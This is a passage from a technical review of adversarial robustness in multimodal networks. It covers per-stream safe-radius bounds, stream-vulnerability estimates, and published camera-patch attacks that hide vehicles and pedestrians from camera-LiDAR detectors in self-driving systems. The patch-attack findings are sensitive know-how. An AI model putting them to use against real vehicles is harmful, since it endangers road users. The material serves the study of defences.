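An attacker has to erase the network's whole margin through either stream, so the numerator is the same for both. Whatever stream 1 contributes to the margin therefore also protects the prediction against attacks on stream 2, and a large contribution doesn't make the dominant stream the harder one to attack.

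If the attacker perturbs both streams, by distances $d_1$ and $d_2$, the lead can fall by at most $\eta_1 d_1 + \eta_2 d_2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that this sum is at most $\sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2}$ times the total length $\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$. The joint perturbation must therefore satisfy

$$\|x - x'\|_2 \ge \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2 + (c_2\tau_2)^2}}$$

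The published proof first shows that the smallest successful perturbation never raises either stream's margin, but the bound holds without that step because a sum of changes can't exceed the sum of their absolute values. With more than two streams, the numerator and the sum under the square root each gain one term for each additional stream, and the single-stream bounds keep the same form.

In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) had already proved the corresponding result for a network with one input. There too, the safe radius depends on the lead, on the distance between two classes' output weights, and on the Lipschitz constant of the layers below. Yang, Wei and colleagues add a separate pair of factors for each stream, which makes it possible to compare the streams.

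In the worked example, let the Lipschitz constants be 3 and 1. The indicators are then 6 and 1.

| Streams under attack | Lower bound on the perturbation |
|---|---|
| Stream 1 only | 6 / 6 = 1 |
| Stream 2 only | 6 / 1 = 6 |
| Both | 6 / √37 ≈ 0.99 |

Access to both streams lowers the bound by only about 1%. The perturbation that would achieve the joint bound moves stream 1 by 0.97 and stream 2 by 0.16, so it is nearly a single-stream attack. If both indicators were 6, the joint bound would be about 0.71, and access to both streams would lower it by 29%. This is why Yang, Wei and colleagues conclude that attacking one stream is enough when its indicator is much larger than the other's.

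The gain from a joint attack also depends on what the budget limits. The theorem limits the combined $\ell_2$ length of the two perturbations. If the budget limited the sum of their lengths instead, the attacker would do best to use it all on stream 1, and the joint bound would be exactly 1. But an attacker may have a separate allowance for each stream, since tampering with a microphone doesn't limit an attack on a camera. *MMCert* (2024), a certified defence for multimodal models, considers bounded perturbations of all the streams. With equal allowances for both streams in the example, the lead could fall by 7 per unit of allowance, so the bound would be 6/7, or about 0.86.

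Zhang and colleagues tried moving the budget towards the more vulnerable stream. They estimate a stream's vulnerability by multiplying the length of the loss gradient for its features by the length of the features. This resembles $c\tau$. With two classes, the error shared by the two gradients cancels in their ratio, which then compares how steeply the lead responds to each stream.

On MOSEI, a network without adversarial defences had 22.87% accuracy under PGD when the attack budget was split equally between streams, and 21.69% when the budget was shifted towards the more vulnerable ones. On UR-FUNNY, a dataset for detecting humour, the shift lowered accuracy from 5.20% to 3.78%. These are small gains for the attacker, but the shift was also limited. With three streams and the setting used, even a stream with all of the estimated vulnerability would get only about 79% of the budget.

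### How preference could make a stream the better target

The theorem contains no term for preference. Yang, Wei and colleagues bring preference in by arguing that it harms a network in two ways.

The network has largely stopped learning from the neglected stream, so that stream's margin stays small and adds little to $N$, which lowers every bound. The network also amplifies changes in the preferred stream. According to Yang, Wei and colleagues, a stream that contributes more gets a larger integration factor, so any change in its margin affects the decision more. They designed the CRMT training procedure to counter both effects.

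Rewriting the bound for stream 1 shows how much each effect matters:

$$\frac{N}{c_1\tau_1} = \frac{\zeta_1}{\tau_1} + \frac{c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{c_1\tau_1}$$

The solo radius, $\zeta_1/\tau_1$, is the safe radius that stream 1 would have if it made the prediction alone and the biases were equal. The remaining term is the extra protection from the rest of the network. In the example, the solo radius is 0.83 and the extra protection is 0.17.

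If better training had given stream 2 a margin of 3 instead of 1, without making it more fragile, the extra protection would be 0.5 and the bound 1.33. The network's safe radius is therefore a quarter smaller than it could have been if training had not neglected stream 2.

Amplification lowers the bound for stream 1 only slightly. Doubling $c_1$ to 4 doubles the effect of a perturbation in stream 1, but it also doubles that stream's contribution to the lead, so the lead rises from 6 to 11. The bound for stream 1 falls from 1 to 0.92, and further increases in $c_1$ cannot push it below the solo radius of 0.83. The bound for stream 2 rises from 6 to 11. A larger integration factor therefore widens the gap between the two bounds mainly by making the neglected stream harder to attack. On inputs where stream 2 favours the wrong class, a larger $c_1$ raises the bound for stream 1 as well.

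An attacker choosing between streams cares about the gap, and for that purpose the argument can be stronger than the version Yang, Wei and colleagues give. Write $s_m = c_m\zeta_m$ for a stream's contribution to the lead and $r_m = \zeta_m/\tau_m$ for its solo radius. If both margins are positive, then

$$\eta_m = \frac{s_m}{r_m}, \qquad \text{so} \quad \eta_1 > \eta_2 \;\text{ exactly when }\; \frac{s_1}{s_2} > \frac{r_1}{r_2}$$

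In the example, stream 1 contributes five times as much as stream 2. According to the bounds, it would still be the better target if its solo radius were four times as large as stream 2's. The preferred stream can therefore be the better target even when it is sturdier, as long as its advantage in sturdiness is smaller than its advantage in contribution.

Contribution and vulnerability may also grow together, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the lead on correct predictions grows, and a network can enlarge that lead simply by scaling up its output weights. Doubling a stream's weights doubles its contribution and its indicator but leaves its solo radius unchanged. If a stream became dominant mostly in this way, it would be a good target. If it became dominant because its encoder learned features that separate the classes widely without responding much to small changes, its solo radius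 would have grown too, and the argument would be weaker.

### A test on Kinetics-Sounds

Yang, Wei and colleagues tested single-stream attacks on Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset with 31 classes of human action, such as playing instruments, that people may be able to both see and hear. The network received the sound and three frames from each clip and processed each stream with a separate ResNet18, a standard image network. The researchers then removed or attacked one stream at a time, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 for each attack.

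After ordinary joint training, the network reached 64.3% accuracy on clean clips.

| Treatment of one stream | Applied to vision | Applied to audio |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Attacked with FGM | 61.6% | 14.3% |
| Attacked with PGD | 61.6% | 11.0% |

Removing audio lowers performance by 41.3 points and removing vision lowers it by 16.3, so audio is the dominant stream in this network. Audio is also by far the better target, since PGD lowers performance by 53.3 points when applied to audio and by 2.7 when applied to vision. Attacks on audio were also more effective in the networks that the researchers trained with balancing or robust-training methods.

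Attacking the audio harms the network more than removing it. Removal takes away the sound's support for the right class, while an attack can make the sound support a wrong one, which corresponds to a negative margin in the theorem. For vision, a perturbation within the budget does much less harm than removal. FGM and PGD also give the same accuracy for vision, which suggests that the loss is nearly linear in the frames over such a short distance.

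This result fits the argument, but a single network with two streams is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of two streams would agree half the time. The difference in reliance also looks too small to explain the result by itself. Removing audio lowers accuracy by about 2.5 times as many points as removing vision, whereas attacking audio lowers it by about 20 times as many as attacking vision. Accuracy need not fall in proportion to the indicators, so these figures don't directly give the indicators' ratio. Still, much of the gap may come from a fragile audio encoder or from a budget of 1.0 meaning different things for audio and visual data.

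Yang, Wei and colleagues also measured the vulnerability indicators in this network and report that audio is clearly the more vulnerable stream. This supports the theorem's account of which stream is weaker, but the indicator combines weights and fragility in one number. An audio encoder that was fragile for reasons unrelated to preference would also raise the indicator. Attacking an audio-only and a vision-only network with the same budget would help separate these explanations. If the audio-only network failed as easily as the multimodal one, preference would explain little of the vulnerability.

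### The missing step from preference to fragility

Yang, Wei and colleagues write that a network could prefer a vulnerable stream, because its preference depends on how well a stream separates the classes. Their approximation, in which one indicator dominates the joint bound, applies when the network has formed such a preference. When they explain the attack results, however, they treat the preferred stream as the one with the larger indicator. Ordinary training does not penalise fragility, so a preferred stream may be fragile, but this is no reason to expect that it usually will be.

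The toy classifier from the first section, with the score $s = a + 10\,b_1$, violates the condition. When both streams favour the right class, stream A contributes 4 to the lead and stream B contributes 2. The encoders pass their inputs through unchanged, so both Lipschitz constants are 1, and the integration factors are 1 for A and 10 for B. The solo radii are therefore 4 for A and 0.2 for B. A contributes twice as much as B, but its solo radius is 20 times as large, so B has the larger indicator.

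The theorem correctly gives bounds of 6 for A and 0.6 for B, which are also the exact distances an attacker needs because the network is linear. The assumption that the preferred stream has the larger integration factor fails here. A stream can contribute a lot through a wide margin and a small factor, or through a narrow margin and a large factor. The practical worry is that a camera in a LiDAR-dominated detector might resemble stream B.

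### What the integration factor measures

The integration factor has no fixed meaning on its own. If we multiply all of stream 1's features by 10 in the worked example and divide the output weights applied to them by 10, every logit stays the same for every input, so nothing that matters to an attacker has changed.

| Quantity for stream 1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Integration factor $c$ | 2 | 0.2 |
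| Margin $\zeta$ | 2.5 | 25 |
| Lipschitz constant $\tau$ | 3 | 30 |
| Contribution $c\zeta$ | 5 | 5 |
| Indicator $c\tau$ | 6 | 6 |

Before the rescaling, stream 1 has the larger integration factor. Afterwards it has the smaller one, although the network relies on it just as much. Comparing integration factors to find the dominant stream could therefore give either answer. The contribution $c\zeta$ is a better measure of reliance on a particular input because rescaling doesn't change it. The advice to enlarge the weaker stream's margin needs the same caution, because scaling up that stream's features increases its margin and Lipschitz constant in proportion, leaving its solo radius unchanged.

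*Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to late fusion, in which each stream produces its own logits and the network takes a weighted average of them. The paper defines a stream's margin as the unnormalized difference between its logits for the two classes. The indicator becomes $w_m\tau_m$, where $w_m$ is the stream's weight in the average. If the weights are equal, fusion amplifies the streams equally, and the bounds rank them by $\tau$ alone. One stream can still dominate such a network by producing larger logits.

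Gong and colleagues also observe that dominance changes between samples and during training, so their method identifies the dominant stream separately for each example. It picks the stream with both the higher confidence in the correct class and the larger margin. An attacker who can choose which stream to attack for each input could exploit this variation, which a single ranking for the whole network doesn't capture.

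The Lipschitz constant has a similar problem with units. Suppose someone records stream 1's input in units a tenth the size, so that every value becomes ten times as large. Its Lipschitz constant falls from 3 to 0.3 and its indicator from 6 to 0.6. The single-stream bounds become 10 and 6, so stream 2 now appears weaker. Using the indicator therefore still involves the difficulty of matching budgets between pixels and spectrograms. Zhang and colleagues' estimate avoids this problem, because rescaling a stream divides the gradient and multiplies the features by the same number, but it relies on the assumption that the fair budget for each stream is a fixed share of its length.

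### Which rival, and which stream

The two single-stream bounds share a numerator only when the rival class is fixed. An attacker usually doesn't care which wrong answer the network gives, so a full guarantee needs the smallest bound over all rival classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues' condition for a single input must likewise hold for every other class.

Suppose the lead over class $j$ is 6, with indicators 6 and 1 as before, and the lead over another class $k$ is 10, with indicators 2 and 20. Class $j$ is the closest rival by logit, and for that class stream 1 appears to be the easier target, with a bound of 1. But a perturbation of stream 2 could conceivably reach class $k$ at a distance of 0.5. Yang, Wei and colleagues display the indicators as a grid with one entry for each pair of classes, so their measurements allow for such differences even though the explanation refers to one preferred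 stream. If streams compete class by class during training, as Huang, Lin and colleagues' proof suggests, the preferred stream should vary somewhat between classes.

Ranking the streams also becomes harder when they mix before the output layer. Yang, Wei and colleagues extend the theorem to intermediate fusion by letting each margin depend on both inputs. Let $\tau_{mn}$ be the most that margin $m$ can move per unit of change to input $n$. The indicator becomes $c_1\tau_{11} + c_2\tau_{21}$ for input 1 and $c_1\tau_{12} + c_2\tau_{22}$ for input 2. Suppose the integration factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 2 and 1. If input 1 affects only the first margin, with a constant of 1, and input 2 affects the two margins with constants of 3 and 1, the indicators are 2 for input 1 and 7 for input 2. The second input is the better target even though the output layer gives more weight to the first branch's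 features, because the second input can disturb those features more.

### Lower bounds are not attack distances

The theorem guarantees that small perturbations fail, but not that slightly larger ones succeed. In the worked example, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 1 in stream 1 or at least 6 in stream 2, but the distances actually needed could be 10 and 6. Stream 2 would then be easier to attack, even though the bounds suggest stream 1.

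How likely that is depends on how loose the bounds are. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the looseness in three stages for a convolutional network with ordinary training and a single input. The Lipschitz constant they could compute for the whole network gave a radius 39.9 times smaller than the best such constant would. Using one constant for all inputs, instead of a local one for the neighbourhood of each input, shrank the radius by another factor of 1.13. The smallest adversarial perturbation they found was 1.82 times the radius from the local constant. Multiplied together, these gaps make the computable radius about 80 times smaller than that perturbation. All three figures are approximate because they estimated the best constants from the largest gradients they could find.

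The ranking would not change if the bounds were equally loose for both streams, but a network's encoders may differ in depth, design and training. A sixfold difference between two indicators would probably hold if each were based on a local constant accurate to within around a factor of two. It could easily be an artefact if the constants were computed by multiplying bounds layer by layer. Exact local constants are available only for small networks, according to Tsuzuku and colleagues, and approximate ones can't be used to certify anything. Yang, Wei and colleagues call the Lipschitz constant of the margin computationally demanding to determine. An evaluator still has to attack each stream to find out which fails first in a real network.

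## The case for the most sensitive or most accessible stream as the target

An attacker who knows how much damage a given outlay does through each stream has no need to know which stream the network relies on. Suppose the loss rises by $g_m$ per unit of worst-case change to stream $m$, and each unit costs the attacker $p_m$ in money or effort. For small changes, spending $B$ on that stream raises the loss by about

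$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_m \approx \frac{B\,g_m}{p_m}$$

The best target is the stream with the highest ratio of sensitivity to cost, $g_m/p_m$. This is the most sensitive stream if all streams cost the same to change, and the cheapest if the costs differ much more than the sensitivities. For example, a unit of change to the LiDAR input might do three times as much damage as a unit of change to the camera image but cost ten times as much. The attacker would then do about 3.3 times as much damage for the same money by changing the camera image. Reliance is not in the formula, so it matters to this attacker only if it affects $g_m$.

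Cheng and colleagues argue that the weakest point of a fusion model in a self-driving car is its most vulnerable stream. They attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone, although they consider the camera less important than LiDAR.

### Camera attacks on detectors that depend on LiDAR

Cheng and colleagues collected published mean average precision (mAP) scores for five of the six detectors to show that LiDAR matters more. Each score comes from a separately trained model, as do the BEVFusion-PKU scores quoted earlier.

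| Detector | Camera only | LiDAR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.664 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.227 | 0.649 | 0.679 |
| TransFusion | – | 0.655 | 0.689 |
| DeepInteraction | – | 0.692 | 0.699 |
| UVTR | 0.362 | 0.609 | 0.654 |

Adding a camera to a LiDAR-only model raises mAP by 0.007 to 0.088, while adding LiDAR to a camera-only model raises it by 0.29 to 0.45 where the table allows the comparison.

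The researchers then ran two attacks, leaving the LiDAR data unaltered in both. The first put a printed pattern, or patch, on the back of a vehicle driving ahead, to stop the detector from finding that vehicle. The second put a patch on the road in front of a stationary car, to hide everything nearby. They also attacked BEVFormer, a detector that uses only cameras.

| Detector | Vehicle patch: target's detection score | Road patch: mAP for the scene |
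|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 → 0.070 | 0.758 → 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 → 0.110 | 0.807 → 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 → 0.189 | 0.850 → 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 → 0.177 | 0.724 → 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 → 0.219 | 0.886 → 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 → 0.168 | 0.824 → 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 → 0.095 | 0.519 → 0.514 |

The vehicle patch lowered the target's mean score across the six fusion models from 0.728 to 0.156. Under attack, every model's average was below 0.3, the minimum score that Cheng and colleagues count as a valid detection. Detection of the other objects in the scene hardly changed.

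BEVFormer lost 90% of its score for the target, and the fusion models lost 79% on average. Clean LiDAR data therefore gave the fusion models little protection, though they also differ from BEVFormer in other ways.

The road patch caused large drops in performance in only two detectors, both of which do far better with LiDAR alone than with cameras alone. It had almost no effect on BEVFormer, which depends entirely on its cameras, so even total reliance on a stream doesn't guarantee that a particular attack through it will work.

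The fusion models also show no sign that detectors that gain less from the camera are safer. DeepInteraction gains only 0.007 mAP from the camera, but the vehicle patch cut its score for the target by 83%. BEVFusion-MIT gains the most from the camera and had the smallest percentage loss, 69%. Five detectors are too few to establish a trend, and the gain from adding a camera is only an indirect measure of reliance on it.

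Each attack also used a single recorded scene. The road results come from 245 frames of one stop at a traffic light, and the vehicle results come from half of a 260-frame clip. Frames from one clip look much alike, so the tests are better evidence of whether such attacks can work than of how often they would work on other roads.

### How the damage gets past clean LiDAR data

A small linear model, which Cheng and colleagues use to show that such attacks are feasible, explains why the second sensor doesn't simply correct the first. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be image features and $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ be LiDAR features. The network joins the two lists and computes each fused feature as a weighted sum:

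$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{2} w_{i,j}\,a_j + \sum_{j=1}^{3} w_{i,2+j}\,b_j$$

If a patch shifts $a_1$ by $\Delta$, then $c_i$ becomes $c_i + w_{i,1}\Delta$. The LiDAR terms don't change, so they don't cancel the shift, and every fused feature with a nonzero weight on $a_1$ is affected. The attack fails if all of these weights are zero.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel $x_i$ shows what determines the size of the effect:

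$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{k}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c_k}\,w_{k,j}\Big)\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each path from the pixel to the loss contributes a product of three factors to the gradient: how much the loss responds to a fused feature, the weight of the image feature in that fused feature, and how much the image feature responds to the pixel. Cheng and colleagues emphasize the weights because larger weights can produce larger gradients. This partly supports the opposing view, since a network that relies on its camera may well give image features large weights.

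But a strong encoder response can outweigh a small fusion weight. Suppose one stream has a fusion weight of 0.1 and an encoder that moves its feature by 20 per unit of input change, while another has a fusion weight of 1 and an encoder response of 1. If the loss responds equally to both fused features, the first stream has twice the gradient of the second. The vulnerability indicator allows for the same trade-off.

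### Why the road patch worked on only two detectors

Cheng and colleagues mapped where changes to the image do the most harm and sorted the detectors into two types. They call a detector object-sensitive if the map's average intensity is more than three times as high on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise. The two BEVFusion detectors are globally sensitive. The other four fusion models and BEVFormer are object-sensitive, which fits the results of the road attack.

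They attribute this to the image encoder. Both BEVFusion models use a Swin Transformer, whose attention layers combine information from separate parts of the image. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer use versions of ResNet, whose filters usually cover 3 by 3 pixels at a time. A pattern on the road can therefore affect the features of a distant pedestrian more easily in a Swin Transformer than in a ResNet.

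The BEVFusion models also combine the sensors in similar ways, so the encoder was not the only possible cause. To test the encoder's effect, the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet as its image encoder, and the sensitive regions became more concentrated on objects. This is good evidence that the encoder affects where a detector is sensitive, but it comes from one retrained model and from sensitivity maps, which don't show how much mAP the change would preserve under attack.

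Cheng and colleagues recommend ResNet as the safer choice. It may help against patches on the background, but it didn't protect detectors from patches on objects. The vehicle patch cut the target's score by 79% to 89% in the three fusion models they list as using ResNet, and by 69% and 76% in the two that use a Swin Transformer.

### What access to a stream costs

The clearest difference in cost is equipment, since a camera attack needs only a printed patch. In a physical test, Cheng and colleagues laid one on a road and photographed three people standing beyond it. They replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs and left the LiDAR data and the other camera views unchanged. BEVFusion-PKU's mean detection score for the three people was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it. For safety and cost reasons, they didn't test the attack on a moving autonomous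 car.

Access also depends on distance. In a separate test on recorded data with a larger road patch, BEVFusion-PKU lost at least 59% of its mAP when the patch was 7 to 9 metres away. It lost about 9% at 9.5 metres and almost nothing at 10 metres, perhaps because a more distant patch covers fewer pixels.

LiDAR may also be the easier target for an attacker who has laser equipment but no copy of the model. The camera attack assumes complete knowledge of the detector, which an attacker might get from open-source code, a leak or reverse engineering. Cheng and colleagues note that an earlier attack fooled fusion models through LiDAR alone, without access to their internals (a black-box setting).

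Cheng and colleagues did not test any LiDAR attacks. They show that attacking the less relied-on stream is enough to make these detectors fail, but not that it is the best target, because a LiDAR attack with the same resources might do even more damage. A fair comparison would need realistic attack budgets for both sensors. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that add or remove LiDAR points, could help with the LiDAR side of that comparison. It bases its attack budgets on emerging hardware capabilities and includes camera-LiDAR fusion detectors.

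A patch also differs from the small perturbations in the formula at the start of this section. It covers a limited area, but the pixels inside can take any printable colour. The patch results are therefore better evidence about access than about sensitivity per unit of change.

Reliance on a stream may matter more in late fusion. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the success of a single-stream attack on a late-fusion system depends heavily on the weight the system gives each sensor. They suggest that an earlier LiDAR-only attack succeeded against Apollo, Baidu's driving software, because Apollo gives more weight to LiDAR. Apollo and Autoware, another publicly available system, both use late fusion, unlike the six detectors Cheng and colleagues attacked. An attacker who chooses the camera because it is cheap to attack could find that the camera has too little influence in these systems.

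The stream a network relies on most can also be the one that is accessible to attackers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked one sensor at a time and found that camera attacks did far more damage than radar attacks. They attribute this partly to the models' strong dependence on camera features.

### A first-order estimate of each stream's vulnerability

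Zhang and colleagues leave cost aside and ask which stream gives the largest rise in loss for a given relative change. Let $x_m$ be the features of stream $m$ inside the network and $\delta_m$ the change that the attack makes to them. The attack obeys the limits

$$\|\delta_m\| \le w_m\,\lambda\,\|x_m\|, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1$$

where $\lambda$ is the overall strength and $w_m$ is the stream's share of the budget. If three streams have equal shares and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the attack can change each stream's features by up to a sixth of their length.

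For small changes, the loss is roughly linear in the features:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \sum_m \delta_m \cdot \nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}$$

Each dot product is largest when $\delta_m$ points along the gradient, and it then equals the length of $\delta_m$ times the length of the gradient. If the attack uses its whole allowance, the loss rises by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m v_m, \qquad v_m = \|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\|\,\|x_m\|$$

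The product $v_m$ is the vulnerability estimate described earlier. Calculating it for every stream takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is much less computation than attacking each stream in turn.

The formula is linear in the shares, so it implies that the attacker should put the entire budget into the stream with the largest $v_m$. But the gradient changes as the perturbation grows, so the stream that is most vulnerable at first may not remain so, and splitting the budget more evenly hedges against that.

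Zhang and colleagues choose such a split. They divide each stream's vulnerability, $v_m$, by the total and apply a softmax with a temperature, which controls how strongly the budget concentrates on the most vulnerable stream. Their main results use a temperature of 0.5, which concentrates the budget only mildly. If three streams account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total vulnerability, they receive about 52%, 29% and 19% of the budget.

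| Division of the budget | Shares | Predicted rise in loss, relative to an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 52%, 29%, 19% | 1.25 |
| All on the first stream | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.8 |

The attack therefore gains less than the estimated amount available. If the streams were equally vulnerable, the softmax would give them equal shares and the attack would gain nothing.

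### What the estimate gains an attacker

Zhang and colleagues attacked HighMMT, a transformer for many kinds of data, on the opinion-video dataset CMU-MOSEI. They compared ordinary PGD with equal shares for each stream against a version that used the softmax shares. On a network without defences, at an attack strength of 0.2, switching to the softmax shares made only the small difference reported earlier. At 0.5, ordinary PGD had already reduced accuracy to zero, so the softmax shares could not lower it further.

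They also tested networks trained with fast adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed by single-step attacks. The four versions differ mainly in how they choose each perturbation's starting point, and FGSM-PCO also adds a loss term to limit overfitting to the attack. At a strength of 0.5, the networks' robust accuracies were as follows:

| Training method | Equal shares | Reallocated shares | Fall, in points |
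|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76% | 55.12% | 0.64 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77% | 58.86% | 4.91 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79% | 58.65% | 5.14 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73% | 53.63% | 8.10 |

The fall from 61.73% to 53.63% is a gain for the attacker, but it is the largest of the four, and the gain for FGSM-RS is almost zero. The streams in that network may be about equally vulnerable, or a gradient taken at the clean features may poorly predict the effect of an attack at this strength. The accuracies alone can't distinguish these explanations.

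At a strength of 0.5, reallocation also lowered robust accuracy for all four methods on UR-FUNNY, by 1.7 to 5.4 points, and on AVMNIST, a dataset of digits as images and sound. On AVMNIST, however, ordinary PGD had already brought accuracy below 2%. The estimate therefore helps in allocating an attack budget across streams, though these tests don't establish that it always identifies the single best stream.

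### The most vulnerable stream and the most relied-on stream in CMU-MOSEI

When Zhang and colleagues attacked one stream at a time in the undefended network, video was the most vulnerable on CMU-MOSEI. If text is the dominant stream there, as *ReconBoost* reports for its own networks, then the most vulnerable stream was not the dominant one.

There is strong evidence that text dominates in this dataset. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning via Uni-Modal Coding and Cross-Modal Prediction* (2022) reports the effect on one model of replacing a stream's features with zeros. Accuracy here is the share of clips correctly classified as negative or not, and correlation measures how closely the predicted sentiment scores follow the true ones.

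| Streams present | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Text, video and audio | 84.8% | 0.765 |
| Video and audio | 71.0% | 0.148 |
| Text and audio | 82.4% | 0.762 |
| Text and video | 83.6% | 0.763 |

The predictions correlate little with the true scores when text is removed, but the correlation hardly changes when video is removed. A second model, in *Cross-Modality Gated Attention Fusion for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2022), had a seven-class accuracy of 53.03% with all streams, 45.08% without text, 52.81% without video and 52.79% without audio. *Robust Incomplete Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Iterative Proxy Correction* (2026) also finds text the most informative stream, using a model trained with randomly missing streams.

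These removal tests did not use HighMMT, the network that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), who introduced HighMMT in *High-Modality Multimodal Transformer*, write that CMU-MOSEI predictions are "dominated by language", but they cite earlier work for this. Text's lead could be smaller in HighMMT. The first removal study attributes that lead partly to BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, while the other streams' encoders started from random weights. HighMMT's initial training instead uses one encoder for all the streams. Text is still very likely the dominant stream in HighMMT, and a removal test on that network would show whether it is.

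A stream can be the most vulnerable and still matter little when removed, because removal and attack change its features in different directions. Setting the features to zero is a perturbation of $-x_m$, whose length is 100% of the feature length. If $\theta$ is the angle between the features and the gradient of the network's score, and the score is roughly linear in the features, then

$$\text{effect of removal} = \|\nabla_{x_m} s\|\,\|x_m\|\,|\cos\theta|, \qquad \text{effect of an equally large attack} = \|\nabla_{x_m} s\|\,\|x_m\|$$

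where $s$ is the score. The attack has at least as much effect as removal, and far more if the features are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Two random directions in a space of 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in size, so the attack would move the score about ten times as far as removal.

Reliance therefore has a limited role in the sensitivity view. When attack budgets are set as a fraction of feature length, a stream that contributes a lot to the score must also have a large vulnerability estimate, since removing the stream can't have a greater effect than attacking it. But a stream that contributes little can have an even larger estimate if its features are poorly aligned with the gradient. Video may be such a stream in CMU-MOSEI, though the argument applies only approximately to HighMMT, which is not linear.

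A real attacker usually has to change the input to an encoder and can't set its features directly. Zhang and colleagues applied their relative limits to the inputs of networks they had trained with their own defence. Robust accuracy was between 10% and 54% at a strength of 0.1, compared with 66% to 69% under the feature attack at 0.5. They caution that such input changes may go beyond values real data can take. But an encoder can turn a small input change into a large feature change, and some encoders may do so more than others. The most vulnerable stream could therefore be video when features are attacked but a different one when inputs are attacked.

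## The case for balanced training as a remedy

Balanced training could protect a network by improving its neglected stream. If an attacker corrupts one stream, the other can still decide the prediction, provided that its support for the right class exceeds the lead the attack gives a wrong one. A neglected stream rarely provides that much support.

Whether balanced training works as a remedy depends on how it achieves the balance. In the worked example for the safe-radius theorem, stream 1 contributes 5 to the correct class's lead and stream 2 contributes 1. Stream 1 has a vulnerability indicator of 6, so a perturbation of length 1.2 could lower the lead by up to 7.2.

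| Effect of training | Contributions of streams 1 and 2 | Largest fall in the lead | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 and 1 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| Stream 2's margin rises from 1 to 3 | 5 and 3 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| The same, and stream 1's output weights shrink by 40% | 3 and 3 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| The same, but stream 1's margin shrinks by 40% instead | 3 and 3 | 7.2 | −1.2 |

In two of these networks, each stream contributes 3. The one with smaller output weights is safe from this perturbation, but the one with a smaller margin may not be, because its first encoder has become worse at separating the classes but no less sensitive.

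Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *See-Saw Modality Balance* that relying heavily on one stream does the most harm when a stream is noisy or missing. In their image-and-text networks, blanking the image reduced performance most on a food dataset, while blanking the text did so on a dataset of hateful memes. This is a good reason to want balance in ordinary use, but blanking a stream measures how much a network relies on it, not how sensitive the network is to changes in it.

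### On-the-fly gradient modulation

Peng and colleagues designed on-the-fly gradient modulation (OGM) to stop the leading stream from using up the shared error that both encoders learn from. For each training batch, the method estimates which stream is ahead and slows the learning of that stream's encoder.

It begins by scoring each stream on each example. The score is the probability that the right class $y_i$ would get from that stream's half of the additive classifier, with the bias split evenly between the halves. For audio, the score and the discrepancy ratio over a batch $B$ are

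$$s_i^a = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W^a\phi^a(x_i^a) + \tfrac{b}{2}\big)_{y_i}, \qquad \rho^a = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} s_i^a}{\sum_{i \in B} s_i^v}$$

The ratio for vision is the reciprocal. Each encoder $u$ then gets a coefficient, which multiplies its gradient $g^u$ in the update:

$$k^u = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(\alpha\rho^u) & \text{if } \rho^u > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \theta^u \leftarrow \theta^u - \eta\, k^u g^u$$

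Suppose the right class gets an average probability of 0.6 from sound and 0.2 from the frames, so the ratio for audio is 3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\tanh(0.3)$ is about 0.29, so OGM multiplies the audio encoder's gradient by about 0.71 and leaves the vision encoder's gradient unchanged. The audio encoder then moves as if its learning rate were 0.00071 instead of 0.001. The vision encoder benefits only indirectly, because the audio encoder takes longer to reduce the shared error and the vision encoder can learn from that error in the meantime.

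Peng and colleagues use validation data to choose $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At a ratio of 3, the audio encoder keeps about 9% of its gradient if $\alpha$ is 0.5 but only 0.5% if $\alpha$ is 1. The coefficient also jumps when the streams are nearly level, so with $\alpha = 1$ a stream that is barely ahead loses 76% of its gradient and one that is barely behind loses none.

Gradients vary from batch to batch because each batch is a random sample, and Peng and colleagues cite evidence that this variation helps networks do well on new data. Multiplying a gradient by 0.71 halves the variance of its noise. The full method, OGM-GE, compensates by adding Gaussian noise with the same covariance $\Sigma$ as the original gradient noise, which brings the total to $(k^2 + 1)\Sigma$. The audio encoder in the example therefore trains with about 1.5 times the usual noise variance, and the vision encoder,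 whose coefficient is 1, trains with twice the usual variance.

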